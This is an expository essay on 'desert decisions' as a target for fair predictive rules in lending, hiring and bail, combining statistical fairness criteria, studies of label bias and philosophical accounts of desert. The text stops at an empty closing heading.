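# Desert decisions: what people deserve, independently of a sensitive attribute, as a target for fair decisions

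## Decisions, records and sensitive attributes

In the statistics of fairness, a desert decision is the decision that a person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities, whatever their race or sex. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose desert decisions as a target for predictive rules, in place of the decisions that employers and lenders have actually made. Records of those past decisions may contain discrimination, and a rule that imitates them closely will reproduce it. Desert decisions are difficult to target, however, because nobody observes them.

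### A lender's files

Suppose a bank wants to automate its lending and has records of 1,000 past applications. Each record includes the applicant's sensitive attribute, nonsensitive characteristics and observed decision. The sensitive attribute, S, is a characteristic such as race or sex that the decision should not depend on. S is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group. The nonsensitive characteristics, V, are the recorded facts about a person that are relevant to the decision. In this example, V is only a repayment record, which is either good or poor. The observed decision, Y, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

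| Group | Repayment record (V) | Applicants | Approvals by loan officers (Y = 1) | Approval rate | Most accurate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | good | 300 | 270 | 90% | approve all |
| S = 1 | poor | 200 | 60 | 30% | refuse all |
| S = 0 | good | 200 | 80 | 40% | refuse all |
| S = 0 | poor | 300 | 30 | 10% | refuse all |

To agree with the loan officers as often as possible, a rule should approve each type of applicant that the officers approved more than half the time, and refuse all others. This rule matches 800 of the 1,000 past decisions, and no other rule using these two facts does better. But it refuses all 200 disadvantaged applicants with good repayment records, 80 of whom the officers had approved. Among applicants with good records, the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 50 percentage points to 100, and the bank's accuracy figures would not show this.

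Something similar happens with real applications. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored by admissions officers on a scale from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then biased them by adding points for men and subtracting points from women. They trained a model on the biased scores, using the application documents but no field for gender. When the average adjustment reached 2.5 points in each direction, the share of women in the model's top fifth fell to almost zero. The top fifth's original scores also fell, because less qualified men had displaced more qualified women.

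Leaving out the gender field did not help, because a model could still predict gender from numerical summaries of the documents. Isley and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model reaches 100%. The model predicting gender reached 99.6%, and still reached 81.2% after the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar cues.

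Features that reveal a sensitive attribute in this way are called proxies, and the harm a biased record does depends heavily on them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed favourable outcomes of disadvantaged people to unfavourable ones in the training data of several standard datasets, trained models without the sensitive attribute, and tested them on unaltered data. They compared how often the models correctly gave a favourable prediction in each group. In a dataset on adult incomes, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with the original data, 0.21 after the researchers changed a fifth of women's favourable outcomes, and 0.55 after they changed all of them. In two other datasets, whose remaining features predicted race rather poorly, even the most extreme alteration made no significant difference. So a bank that deletes S from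 its files may solve its problem or barely reduce it, depending on what else the files contain.

### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probability of the other. In the bank's files, Y and S are not independent, because the officers approved 66% of advantaged applicants and 22% of disadvantaged ones. That gap alone proves little, since good repayment records were more common in the advantaged group (60% against 40%) and a lender has good reason to care about repayment. The comparison among people with the same V matters more.

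Suppose a second bank receives exactly the same applicants, but its officers pay attention only to the repayment record.

| Repayment record (V) | Approvals, S = 1 | Approvals, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| good | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| poor | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| all applicants | 280 of 500 (56%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

The decision depends on S in the bottom row, but not within any of the rows above. Once an applicant's repayment record is known, also knowing their group doesn't help predict the decision. This is conditional independence, written Y ⊥ S | V ("Y is independent of S given V"). The 12-point gap in the totals comes entirely from the different mix of records in the two groups.

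The first bank fails this test, with approval rates of 90% and 40% among applicants whose records are equally good. This does not prove discrimination, because the officers may have known something relevant that was not in the files. An experiment can rule out that explanation. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, each randomly given a Black-sounding or a White-sounding name. In the 4,870 résumés that Zhang and colleagues re-analysed, 9.65% of those with White-sounding names led to a callback, against 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, a difference in qualifications is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A hiring rule fitted to these callbacks would be based on decisions that the name had influenced.

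### The usual criteria of fairness

Much of the research on fair prediction goes back to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than their white counterparts to have received a high-risk score. The tool looked fair on another measure, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can meet both standards unless its predictions are perfect.

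More definitions followed. In their survey *Fairness in machine learning*, de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026) find several still in use and no agreed guidelines for choosing among them. The most common are statements of independence. In the list below, Ŷ is the decision that a rule predicts, and a score is the probability from which the rule derives that decision.

- Statistical parity: Ŷ is independent of S, so both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate.
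- Conditional statistical parity: Ŷ is independent of S given V, so the rates are equal among people with the same relevant characteristics.
- Equalised odds: Ŷ is independent of S given Y, so the rates are equal among people with a favourable record, and equal again among people with an unfavourable one.
- Equal opportunity: the same requirement, but only among people with a favourable record (Y = 1).
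- Calibration: Y is independent of S given the score, so a given score goes with the same share of favourable records in both groups.

The last three contain Y and treat it as the truth against which to judge the rule. That is reasonable where Y is an event, such as the repayment of a loan. Reoffending is a harder case, because the data usually record arrests, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. Using Y this way has odd consequences where Y is somebody's past decision. A rule that reproduced all 1,000 of the first bank's decisions exactly would approve, in each group, every applicant the officers had approved and none they had refused. It would fully satisfy equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, while keeping all of the officers' bias.

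Calibration is no harder to meet. If the bank scores each applicant with the approval rate from their row of the first table, only disadvantaged applicants with good repayment records receive 0.4. The officers approved 40% of them, so the score is calibrated even though it reproduces the officers' unequal treatment.

Statistical parity and conditional statistical parity do not use Y, and the copying rule would fail both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments on a lending example with biased records. Of the requirements tested, only statistical parity and removing the sensitive attribute from the inputs kept the bias under control, and neither uses the recorded outcome. The admissions study shows, however, that removing the attribute is unreliable when proxies for it are strong.

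A biased record can also make a rule look fairer when it is becoming less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such a case for models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures. As the researchers corrupted more of the reference outlines for one group, the performance gap between groups, measured against those outlines, fell from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against clean outlines, it rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The same problem can arise in lending, where a bank has no unbiased set of decisions to check against.

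Statistical parity avoids this problem but ignores what applicants have done. Isley and colleagues point out that equal rates penalise a group that really is better qualified on average. Conditional statistical parity avoids this objection as long as V contains the right facts.

### Predicting the record under a constraint

In practice, developers usually want a rule that is accurate and also meets a fairness criterion. The standard method is to choose, from all rules d that turn S and V into a score, the one that minimises R(d) subject to C(d) = 0. Here R(d) measures the error in predicting Y, and C(d) measures how far the rule departs from the criterion. Developers can also adjust the data before training, or set a different cut-off for each group afterwards, for the same purpose.

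A constraint can only shrink the set of available rules, so the best remaining rule predicts Y no better than before and usually worse. The first bank's unconstrained rule agreed with the officers in 800 of 1,000 cases. Under conditional statistical parity, the best rule approves everyone with a good repayment record and refuses everyone else, and agreement drops to 760. Under statistical parity, agreement is at most 680 on average. One way to reach that figure is to approve all 200 disadvantaged applicants with good records but only 200, chosen at random, of the 300 advantaged applicants with equally good records. Both groups then have a 40% approval rate, but people with the same record are again treated differently.

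The trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be steep. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 4,000 records, an unconstrained model predicted Y with an AUC of 0.772. With the constraint that S should have no average causal effect on the prediction, the AUC was 0.628.

How much the loss of accuracy matters depends on what Y is. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) studied diabetes screening using US health survey data. Patients tend to benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. To screen every ethnic group at the same rate, doctors would have to screen White patients with a risk above about 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk was above about 2.5%. Some White patients would then be tested needlessly, and some Asian patients would miss a useful test. Because Y here is a fact about the patient, whether they have diabetes,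 less accurate decisions harm patients' health.

The bank's case is different. When it moves from the unconstrained rule to conditional statistical parity, it loses 40 agreements with the officers' decisions, all in the table's row for disadvantaged applicants with good records. The constrained rule approves all 200 of these applicants, including 120 whom the officers had refused. By the bank's measure those 120 approvals are errors, but they are in fact errors only if the officers were right to refuse, which is in doubt.

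The researchers in the admissions study had kept the original scores, so they could test their models against both the original and the spoiled scores. Models built on the full text of the applications predicted the spoiled scores more accurately than models restricted to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, but they predicted the original scores less accurately. A developer with only the spoiled scores would therefore have picked the worse model.

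### A different target

If recorded decisions are the problem, one response is to stop predicting them and look for the fairer decisions hidden behind them. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) describes a model in which each recorded decision starts out fair and then changes with a probability that depends on the person's group. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses much the same model for a loan application. Neither paper uses the word "desert" for the hidden decision. Philosophers use that word for what a person deserves because of what they have done or what they are like. Desert entered the literature on algorithms as a general principle of fairness in a 2023 textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan.

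Ping Zhang, Naiwen Ying and Wang Miao, statisticians at Peking University, turned the principle into a variable in March 2026. They propose that every individual has a desert decision, written Y*, which the observed decision Y measures imperfectly. A fair rule should predict Y* from V. Unfairness is the extent to which Y and Y* differ, which happens when the bank refuses deserving people or approves undeserving ones. Because the rule does not use S, its developers need no separate fairness constraint, and they can predict Y* more accurately without making the rule less fair. However, Y* is never recorded, so any estimate of it rests on assumptions about how the unfairness came about. Zhang and colleagues expect some readers to find the construct "metaphysical or unverifiable", and they defend it by pointing to the statistical methods it leads to.

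## What it is to deserve a decision

Zhang and colleagues take the idea of desert from the philosophers Joel Feinberg, Wojciech Sadurski and David Miller, who wrote about justice in general rather than predictive rules. The idea suits some decisions better than others. People often speak of deserving a job, but it is less clear that anyone deserves a loan, or that a defendant can deserve to wait for trial in jail.

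### Person, treatment and base

Much of the modern discussion starts from Feinberg's *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970). Feinberg wrote that to say a person deserves something is to say that there is "a certain sort of ..." in their having it. This propriety must come from "some possessed characteristic or prior activity" of the person, as quoted in Grant Babcock's survey of the essay and the replies to it. Philosophers now call that characteristic or activity the desert base. Desert is then a relation between a person, a treatment and a base, as when a student deserves a high grade for writing a good paper.

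Feinberg thought it impossible to give a complete list of the bases of desert, because what makes someone deserve one treatment may not make them deserve another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* collects some of his examples. A researcher deserves gratitude for perfecting a serum against a disease, an injured worker deserves compensation from a negligent employer, and a diligent official deserves promotion.

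Feinberg also separated basic desert from derived desert. On his view, people most basically deserve an attitude, such as approval or disapproval. They deserve a treatment when it fittingly expresses that attitude. For example, an A expresses approval of a student's work, and an F expresses serious disapproval.

The desert decision, Y*, contains only part of this relation, because it pairs an applicant with a treatment (approval or refusal) and leaves out the base. A fact in V can matter to a lender without being something for which the applicant deserves a loan, so the base is not simply V. Someone has to decide which of the recorded facts are bases for the treatment, and they cannot determine that from the data.

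### Entitlement, eligibility, merit and need

Feinberg used the American presidency to separate desert from eligibility and entitlement, which people often confuse with it. To be eligible for the office, a candidate must be at least thirty-five and a natural-born citizen. To deserve it, the candidate must be intelligent, honest and fair-minded, and have a programme that is good for the country. To be entitled to it, the candidate must win a majority of the electoral votes. A dishonest candidate who wins that majority is therefore entitled to the office, even if a better candidate deserved it.

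Entitlement comes from meeting the rules of an actual institution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a racing driver who is well ahead when debris on the track makes him crash just before the finish line. The driver who crosses first is entitled to win, but the one who crashed had driven better all race and arguably deserved to. If a rich man leaves his fortune to a vicious grandchild who never treated him with respect, and nothing to a kind, poor one, the law entitles the vicious grandchild to the money, though he has done nothing to deserve it.

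Merit is a broader idea on some accounts. Miller, in his 1999 book *Principles of Social Justice*, uses "merit" for a person's admirable qualities and "desert" for cases in which the person is responsible for a result. A man can merit admiration for good looks that he was born with, but he does not deserve it. The distinction bears on the "actions, efforts, or abilities" that Zhang and colleagues name as grounds for a desert decision, since an ability that someone has never exercised looks more like merit than desert. Much depends here on how strictly one reads "responsible". Miller, in *In Defence of Desert*, holds that Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds, and that nobody needs to ask how much of the performance came from good genes. It is enough that Bolt drove his own legs forward and meant to win. So people can deserve things for what they intentionally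 do with a talent, even if they did not earn the talent. (John Rawls, the best-known critic of desert, denied this.)

Need is yet another kind of reason. An employee who works hard and has a sick family may have two good arguments for a raise, but only the hard work is an argument from desert in Miller's sense. In everyday speech, people also say that every child deserves an education or that a sick child deserves care. Miller calls some of these uses "sham desert" because the speaker is really appealing to a right or to some other consideration. An applicant who says "I deserve this loan" may mean that she needs the money, or that she meets the bank's published conditions.

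### Why rules do not settle what people deserve

On the actual-institution account, a person deserves a treatment on some basis exactly when an institution that governs them has a rule granting that treatment on that basis. If this account were right, the published conditions would be enough, and a statistician could read off what applicants deserve from the deciding institution's rules.

Almost all philosophers reject the account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, people can deserve things that no rule grants them. An athlete who has trained for years deserves a chance to compete even if the organisers cancel the event and no rulebook promises her one. Second, some institutions are terrible. Slavery could include a rule that strong and healthy slaves must pick cotton without pay, and the account implies that those slaves deserve to do so. In lending, it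 implies that a bank could make everyone from a certain district deserve refusal just by writing a policy of refusing them.

A natural fix is to appeal to the rules of an ideal institution instead of an actual one. The slave's treatment is then undeserved, because no ideal institution would include slavery. But this works only if we can say what makes an institution ideal. If an ideal institution is one that gives people what they deserve, the explanation is circular, because it uses desert to define the institution that is supposed to explain desert. Zhang and colleagues come close to this circularity when they describe the desert decision as the appropriate one in an idealised setting where people "receive what they rightfully deserve". The description is true enough, but it would not help a loan officer decide whether an applicant deserved approval.

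One could break the circle by defining an ideal institution as one that produces the most overall benefit. Desert would then depend on consequences, but people often don't deserve the treatment that would have the best consequences. The philosopher E. F. Carritt described a town where a cruel crime has become common and the police cannot catch anyone. Hanging an innocent man whom everybody believes guilty might deter the criminals, but he would not deserve to hang. Institutions that are decent but not the best possible also pose a problem. A skater who wins a competition under reasonable rules seems to deserve her medal, even if the ideal rules would have required a longer programme and a different uniform.

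Institutions still matter to desert. Nobody can deserve first place in a motor race where there are no motor races, or a mortgage where there are no lenders. Some philosophers conclude that all desert depends on institutions. Others reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that institutions settle only the form of a reward, such as the metal of a trophy, while effort and performance explain why the winner deserves anything at all. Someone living alone, without institutions, who builds a shelter and grows crops seems to deserve the benefit of them. The second view also allows people to criticize a bank's rules for refusing deserving people, which they couldn't do if desert came entirely from those rules.

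### Which facts can be desert bases

If rules cannot pick out the bases, perhaps general principles can. The least controversial principle philosophers have proposed is the aboutness principle, which Feinberg mentioned. Under this principle, a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person, so a sister's heroism does not make her brother deserve a medal. But taken literally, the principle excludes very little. For example, it is a fact about the innocent man in Carritt's town that hanging him would deter crime.

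A stronger principle rules that case out. According to the responsibility principle, which Sadurski defended in *Giving Desert Its Due* (1985), people can deserve something only on a basis for which they are responsible. The student is responsible for her paper, but the innocent man is not responsible for the deterrent effect of his death.

The usual counterexample comes from Fred Feldman. Diners fall ill because a restaurant carelessly served them spoiled food. They seem to deserve compensation, and the base is the harm they suffered, for which they are not responsible. Similarly, a person who has been grossly insulted deserves an apology. Defenders of the principle have two main replies. Saul Smilansky suggests that people who fall below some baseline through no fault of their own can deserve help for that reason, which keeps a negative link with responsibility. Others say that justice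 requires the restaurant to compensate the diners but that, strictly speaking, the diners do not deserve compensation.

The second reply sounds a little like a verbal manoeuvre, and the counterexample probably defeats the principle as a claim about all desert. It is a weaker objection for decisions that use predictive rules, such as hiring and lending. The diners and the insulted person deserve compensation for a wrong, but employers and banks do not normally give people jobs or loans to compensate for having wronged them. In these decisions, it remains plausible that people must bear some responsibility for whatever makes them deserving.

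The timing of desert is harder to settle. Feinberg, Sadurski and Miller hold that what a person deserves now depends on what they have done or what they are like now. This explains why it would be wrong to punish someone for a crime they have not yet committed, however certain the prediction. Feldman and David Schmidtz disagree, and allow some desert on the basis of future performance. Schmidtz argues that people can come to deserve an opportunity by what they later do with it, so it may be too soon to tell whether a newly admitted student deserves her place.

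Critics object that a person can deserve something today only because of a fact that holds today, and a future performance is not such a fact. *Desert or dignity* (Napoletano, 2024) adds an objection to Schmidtz's treatment of wages. Suppose an employee does far more than the job requires, and months later the employer pays her properly for it. On Schmidtz's view, the employer, having paid, would now deserve the extra work she did. That seems wrong, because the employer has settled a debt, and the extra work was still more than anyone could have expected of her. This is a good objection to applying Schmidtz's view to both sides of a bargain, but it doesn't show that a student can never come to deserve her place.

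### Effort, performance and contribution

People who accept all these principles can still disagree about which past facts count. The three most common candidates are effort, performance (how well someone did) and contribution (what their work added to a shared result).

Michael Boylan's example of two puzzle makers shows how far a person's result can differ from the work they did. The first receives a jigsaw puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it. The second starts with an empty table and completes 80%. The first did a quarter of the work that the second did and had no part in producing his head start, but by the usual standard he deserves the credit because his puzzle is finished. A lender who compares two applicants' savings without asking what each began with is judging them in much the same way.

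Miller discusses a similar disagreement with his colleague G. A. Cohen. Two people try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree, but only the agile one succeeds. Cohen insisted that the owner should thank them equally, while Miller thought that the successful rescuer could deserve more. Part of Miller's case for rewarding performance is practical, because intentions are hard to observe and institutions can usually reward only what people achieve. A school can sometimes reward both, with one prize for the best results and another for the greatest effort to improve, but he regards this as exceptional. The practical argument explains why records contain more about achievement than effort, but it does not show that achievement is what makes people deserving.

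A further difficulty concerns the common belief that workers deserve to earn in proportion to what they contribute. Economists often measure a worker's contribution as the difference between a firm's output with that worker and without them. Behrle argues in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* that people can deserve something on the basis of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about them, and that in a complex economy, the size of the difference any one worker makes is mostly a fact about other workers.

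Behrle's *You Didn't Earn That* illustrates the second step with a thought experiment. A hundred workers build a magical house of mud and thatch, each bringing so little material that the house would have gone up without any one of them. The house multiplies anything put inside it by a hundred. Ninety-nine of the workers then bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last brings ten, so 109 bushels become 10,900. Without the last worker the total would fall by 1,000 bushels, and without any other worker by only 100. Pay in proportion to these differences would give the last worker ten times as much as each of the others. But most of her 1,000 bushels come from a house that the others helped to build, and since no single builder was essential, nobody's measured contribution includes their work on the house.

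Everyone depends on other people, and Behrle accepts that this alone doesn't show that anyone deserves less. If two workers each need the other to produce anything, removing either one reduces output to zero, so the measure gives them equal credit and their pay reflects the dependence. The problem arises when one worker depends on a large group whose members are individually dispensable. Behrle's argument is about large differences in income, so it applies to a hiring or promotion decision only where V contains figures of the same sort. A salesperson's revenue is one example, since it depends on a product that other people designed and made. An employer who attributes that revenue to the salesperson's work alone will overstate what she deserves, even if nobody in the firm has ever discriminated.

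### A job

Of the decisions that people now hand to predictive rules, hiring is the one most plausibly about desert. We naturally say that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, and this explains what is wrong with giving it to the owner's nephew. Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, makes the same point about favouritism in promotion and about racial and gender pay gaps. Hiring also has a plausible desert base, because applicants have usually done something for which they are responsible, such as earning a degree or doing a previous job well.

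Employers, however, hire people for the work they will do. Past work can make an applicant deserving, and it is also evidence about future work, but the two can support different decisions. Suppose an excellent surgeon has injured her hand. Her record is as good as ever, but no hospital should hire her to operate. If she still deserves the post, then the deserved decision is the wrong one. Otherwise, what she deserves depends on her present ability, and her record matters mainly as evidence of that ability.

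Jobs are also scarce, and whether someone is the best-qualified applicant depends on who else applied. A candidate with the same V may therefore deserve a post when the other applicants are weak but not when they are strong. A desert decision that depends only on the applicant's own characteristics fits a callback or a place on a shortlist better than it fits a single vacancy.

People other than the applicants may also deserve something. In *Deserving the Option to Give*, Moriarty (2025) argues that people can deserve to decide who gets their wealth or a job, as well as to receive such things. A woman who has built up a bakery over thirty years might deserve to choose who takes it over. If so, her claim to choose can conflict with the best candidate's claim to be chosen. Y* leaves out her claim because it concerns only what the applicant deserves. Her claim would not cover every choice, since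 it is hard to see how building a good bakery could make someone deserve the power to turn people away because of their race. But it may matter a good deal when she is choosing between two suitable candidates.

It is less clear that people can deserve their pay than that they can deserve a job. Feinberg thought that people deserve income at most as compensation for burdens, not as a prize or reward, so a refuse collector should get more for doing an unpleasant job. Napoletano goes further and denies that anyone deserves a wage. A wage is part of an exchange of labour for money, and if the parties to that exchange can deserve what they get, it is hard to explain why parties to other exchanges cannot. But we don't say that a customer who pays for seeds at a garden shop deserves the seeds. If the shopkeeper takes the money and keeps the seeds, the broken agreement fully explains the injustice.

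The obvious reply is that labour involves effort and contribution, while shopping does not. Napoletano answers that effort and contribution occur outside employment too. Good parents contribute a great deal, and few people think they deserve a salary for it. Saying that only effort made in a job counts assumes that jobs are special, which is the point in dispute. Perhaps a defender of desert could accept that good parents deserve a salary, as the philosopher Thomas Mulligan is at least willing to do. But the puzzle extends to lending, where the case for desert is already weaker.

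### A loan

A loan is also an exchange of money now for more money later. In Zhang and colleagues' lending example, the desert decision depends on characteristics associated with the risk of default, such as income, debt-to-income ratio, and the number of overdue payments. Only the overdue payments are clearly a record of something the applicant has done.

Three people apply to a bank for a loan. Two have repaid every debt on time for ten years, but one works at a hospital and the other at a factory that will close in the spring. The third has never worked or borrowed, and lives on a large inheritance. A bank that wants to avoid defaults will approve the hospital worker and the heir and refuse the factory worker. That may be sensible, but it would be strange to say that the heir deserves the loan and the factory worker doesn't, since the factory worker has a perfect repayment record and the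 heir has done nothing to earn it.

One way to defend the idea that people deserve loans is to narrow the desert base to conduct. Somebody who has always paid her debts deserves trust, and lending to her could be a fitting way to express it, much as a high grade expresses approval. This fits Feinberg's account well. But it would change the desert decision in the lending example, because income would count only as a sign of how someone had behaved. A bank that followed it would approve the factory worker and expect to lose money on such loans.

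On the other defence, which draws on Schmidtz, a borrower comes to deserve the loan by repaying it. Desert then depends on repayment, which is what the bank is trying to predict. But this also means that nobody deserves the loan when they apply, and an applicant whom the bank refuses never has the chance to deserve it. One could say that she would have repaid, and so would have come to deserve the money, but this claim about what would have happened is very different from the ordinary idea that a person has earned something.

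So most lending decisions are better described as prudent or imprudent than as deserved or undeserved. But refused applicants can still object to being assessed on irrelevant grounds. The first bank's officers treated applicants from different groups very differently even when their repayment records were equally good. If group membership caused that difference, it was unjust whether or not anybody deserved a loan. Napoletano explains unequal pay similarly. Female engineers who earn less than men for the same work suffer an indignity, because the firm is treating them as less than real engineers, and we can see that this is wrong without first deciding what engineers deserve.

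### Bail

A bail decision determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts commonly base the decision on the chance that the defendant will flee or commit another crime, and tools that score this chance raise the same disputes as COMPAS.

Desert fits pretrial detention worst of all. The court has not yet found that the defendant committed the alleged crime, so he cannot be said to deserve detention for it. Nor can he deserve it for the predicted crime, unless people can deserve to lose their liberty for things they have not done. Even philosophers who think people can deserve things for their future conduct offer little help, because they can hold that this is true only of benefits such as jobs and university places, and never of punishment. A defendant who has skipped bail before has at least done something relevant, but the court would still detain him to make sure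 he turns up this time.

If an unconvicted defendant should go free, the better explanation is that he has a right to liberty, which he did not have to earn and which the state needs strong grounds to override. Sentencing is different because punishment for a crime someone has committed is one of the oldest examples of desert, so a judge can ask what sentence the offender deserves. But when the judge adds two years because a tool predicts further crimes, those two years raise the same problem as bail.

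### Degrees of desert, and reasons that outweigh it

Even where desert does apply, it is not obvious that a binary variable like Y* can represent it. Feinberg's distinction between polar and non-polar desert gives some support for treating desert as binary. In polar desert, people can deserve either good or ill, as with reward and punishment. In non-polar desert, as with prizes, people either deserve the thing or do not. A job or a loan looks non-polar, because an applicant who does not deserve it need not deserve anything bad.

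Feinberg's other example of non-polar desert was grades, however, and grades come in degrees. A student with mediocre work deserves a C. One person can also deserve a thing more strongly than another does, or deserve it only slightly. Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn degrees into a yes or a no, and desert may not determine where it goes. Miller similarly argues that desert can justify paying some people more than others without fixing how much more. Suppose a bank scores applicants out of 100 and approves those above 60, then raises the cut-off to 70 when its own borrowing costs rise. An applicant with a score of 65 has done nothing differently, but if her desert decision follows the bank's cut-off, it has changed from 1 to 0.

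A cut-off makes more sense where desert is only a qualifying condition. Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should have to support themselves, and Miller reads this as a threshold version of desert. On this reading, anyone who contributes something, or offers to, qualifies for support, and other principles determine how much they get.

Those other principles can also compete with desert directly. Miller describes a 2009 experiment by John Scott and Brian Bornstein in which people imagined running a warehouse and divided supplies between two workers who differed in need and productivity. When the supplies were medicine and the warehouse was responding to a flood, 14.8% still divided them purely by productivity, which gave the more productive worker twice the medicine he needed and the other worker half of what he needed. Another 29.7% considered both need and productivity.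 Without the flood, only 34.1% went by need alone. Many people evidently think that desert matters even when somebody is ill, and many also think that need can outweigh it.

Feinberg agreed that other considerations can outweigh desert. He wrote that a person's deserving something is "always a reason" for giving it to them, but not always a conclusive one. If the fastest runner pulls a muscle and comes second, the judges should give the trophy to the winner, even though the injured runner deserved it more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count every difference between Y and Y* as unfairness. Suppose a bank has money for one more mortgage this month and has promised it to an applicant who barely qualifies. A more deserving applicant arrives the next day, and the bank keeps its promise. The bank has treated nobody unfairly, but if the second applicant deserved a mortgage, their measure counts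 her as a victim of discrimination.

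## The deserved decision as an unobserved outcome

Desert fits lending rather badly, but Zhang and colleagues use a loan to define the desert decision formally:

U* = g(V, ε*), with Y* = 1 if U* > 0 and Y* = 0 otherwise.

The function g is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns an applicant's characteristics into a score. U* is that score minus the cut-off for approval, so a positive U* means the applicant has cleared the cut-off. The error term ε* covers whatever affects the score besides the recorded characteristics V, and is independent of the other variables. The sensitive attribute S does not appear in the formula.

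Suppose a third bank has 1,000 applicants. In the advantaged group, 300 have good repayment records and 200 have poor ones, and in the disadvantaged group the numbers are reversed. A good record puts an applicant 10 points above the cut-off, and a poor one 10 points below. The error term then lowers some applicants' scores by 15 points and raises others' by 15.

| Repayment record (V) | U* if ε* = −15 (30% of people) | U* if ε* = 0 (50%) | U* if ε* = +15 (20%) | Share with Y* = 1 |
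|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −5 | 10 | 25 | 70% |
| poor | −25 | −10 | 5 | 20% |

Two people with the same record can therefore deserve different decisions. Because ε* is independent of S, the shares in the last column are the same in both groups, which is the conditional independence Y* ⊥ S | V. Overall, 50% of advantaged applicants and 40% of disadvantaged applicants deserve approval, because good records are more common in the advantaged group. In the earlier model from *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, the hidden fair decision is unconditionally independent of S, so the same share of each group must have a favourable one.

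### What the error term stands for

The error term can move an applicant with a good record from deserving a loan to not deserving it, so it matters what the term represents. Zhang and colleagues call it only an independent error term, but they link their model to discrete choice theory, which economists use to study how people choose among a fixed set of options. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train explains the error term in such models as the factors the researcher does not observe. The observed and unobserved factors together determine the choice fully, so it looks random only to someone who doesn't know all of them.

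This interpretation suits desert. One applicant may have missed payments because she was in hospital, and another because he didn't bother to pay. The bank's files show the same poor record for both, but the difference in their reasons could well be a desert base. In that case, there is a fact about what each applicant deserves, but the bank doesn't know it.

ε* can't be pure chance, because desert requires a base, a fact about the person that makes them deserve the decision. If ε* were pure chance, two applicants who were alike in every respect, recorded and unrecorded, could still deserve different decisions, and no fact about either of them would explain why.

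To describe desert, Train's account must be changed so that the unobserved factors include only facts about the applicant. His models describe what a decision-maker will do, so their unobserved factors include anything that affects the choice, such as a loan officer's bad mood. That mood may explain why Y differs from Y*, but it is not part of Y*.

Treating ε* as unrecorded facts also makes its independence from S harder to assume. Unlike the roll of a die, the reasons for missed payments may depend on race. If employers more often pay disadvantaged workers late, a larger share of the disadvantaged applicants with poor records will have a good excuse. Knowing an applicant's group would then change the probability that they deserve a loan, even given their repayment record.

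### Absent unfairness, or deserved?

Zhang and colleagues describe Y* both as the decision a person "rightfully deserves" and as the decision "that would have been made in the absence of unfairness", but these two decisions may differ.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of an employer who hires the applicants most likely to accept a low salary. Treating similar people alike would then mean treating applicants alike if they are equally willing to work for little, whatever their ability. Suppose that this employer also turns away everyone from the disadvantaged group, and that skill at the job determines who deserves an interview.

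| Applicant | Group | Skilled | Would accept low pay | Employer's decision | Decision without group bias | Deserved decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | S = 1 | yes | no | refuse | refuse | interview |
| Ben | S = 1 | no | yes | interview | interview | refuse |
| Carol | S = 0 | no | yes | refuse | interview | refuse |
| Dan | S = 0 | yes | no | refuse | refuse | interview |

Without group bias, the employer would have changed only his decision about Carol, and interviewed her. She did not deserve an interview, though it was wrong to refuse her because of her group. Judged by the deserved decisions, he made mistakes about three other applicants. The last two columns would be identical if the employer had wanted skilled workers. So removing bias from a decision reveals what people deserve only if the decision-maker's standard is otherwise right. Neither column depends on group,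 so we cannot use conditional independence to determine which is Y*.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) makes this condition explicit. It assumes that each case has an unknown, unbiased true label, and that the recorded labels come from someone who tries to be accurate but is biased against certain groups. Formally, the recorded labelling is the closest to the truth of all those with a given amount of bias. This is reasonable for a careful examiner marking scripts, but the employer in the table was never trying to find out who deserved an interview. Correcting his decisions for group bias would only recover his preference for cheap labour.

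The loan model leaves the same question open, because someone has to choose g. If the bank chooses g, Y* is the decision the bank's policy would produce if its staff applied it faithfully. An applicant with Y* = 1 is entitled to the loan under that policy, but may not deserve it.

### The desert decision rule

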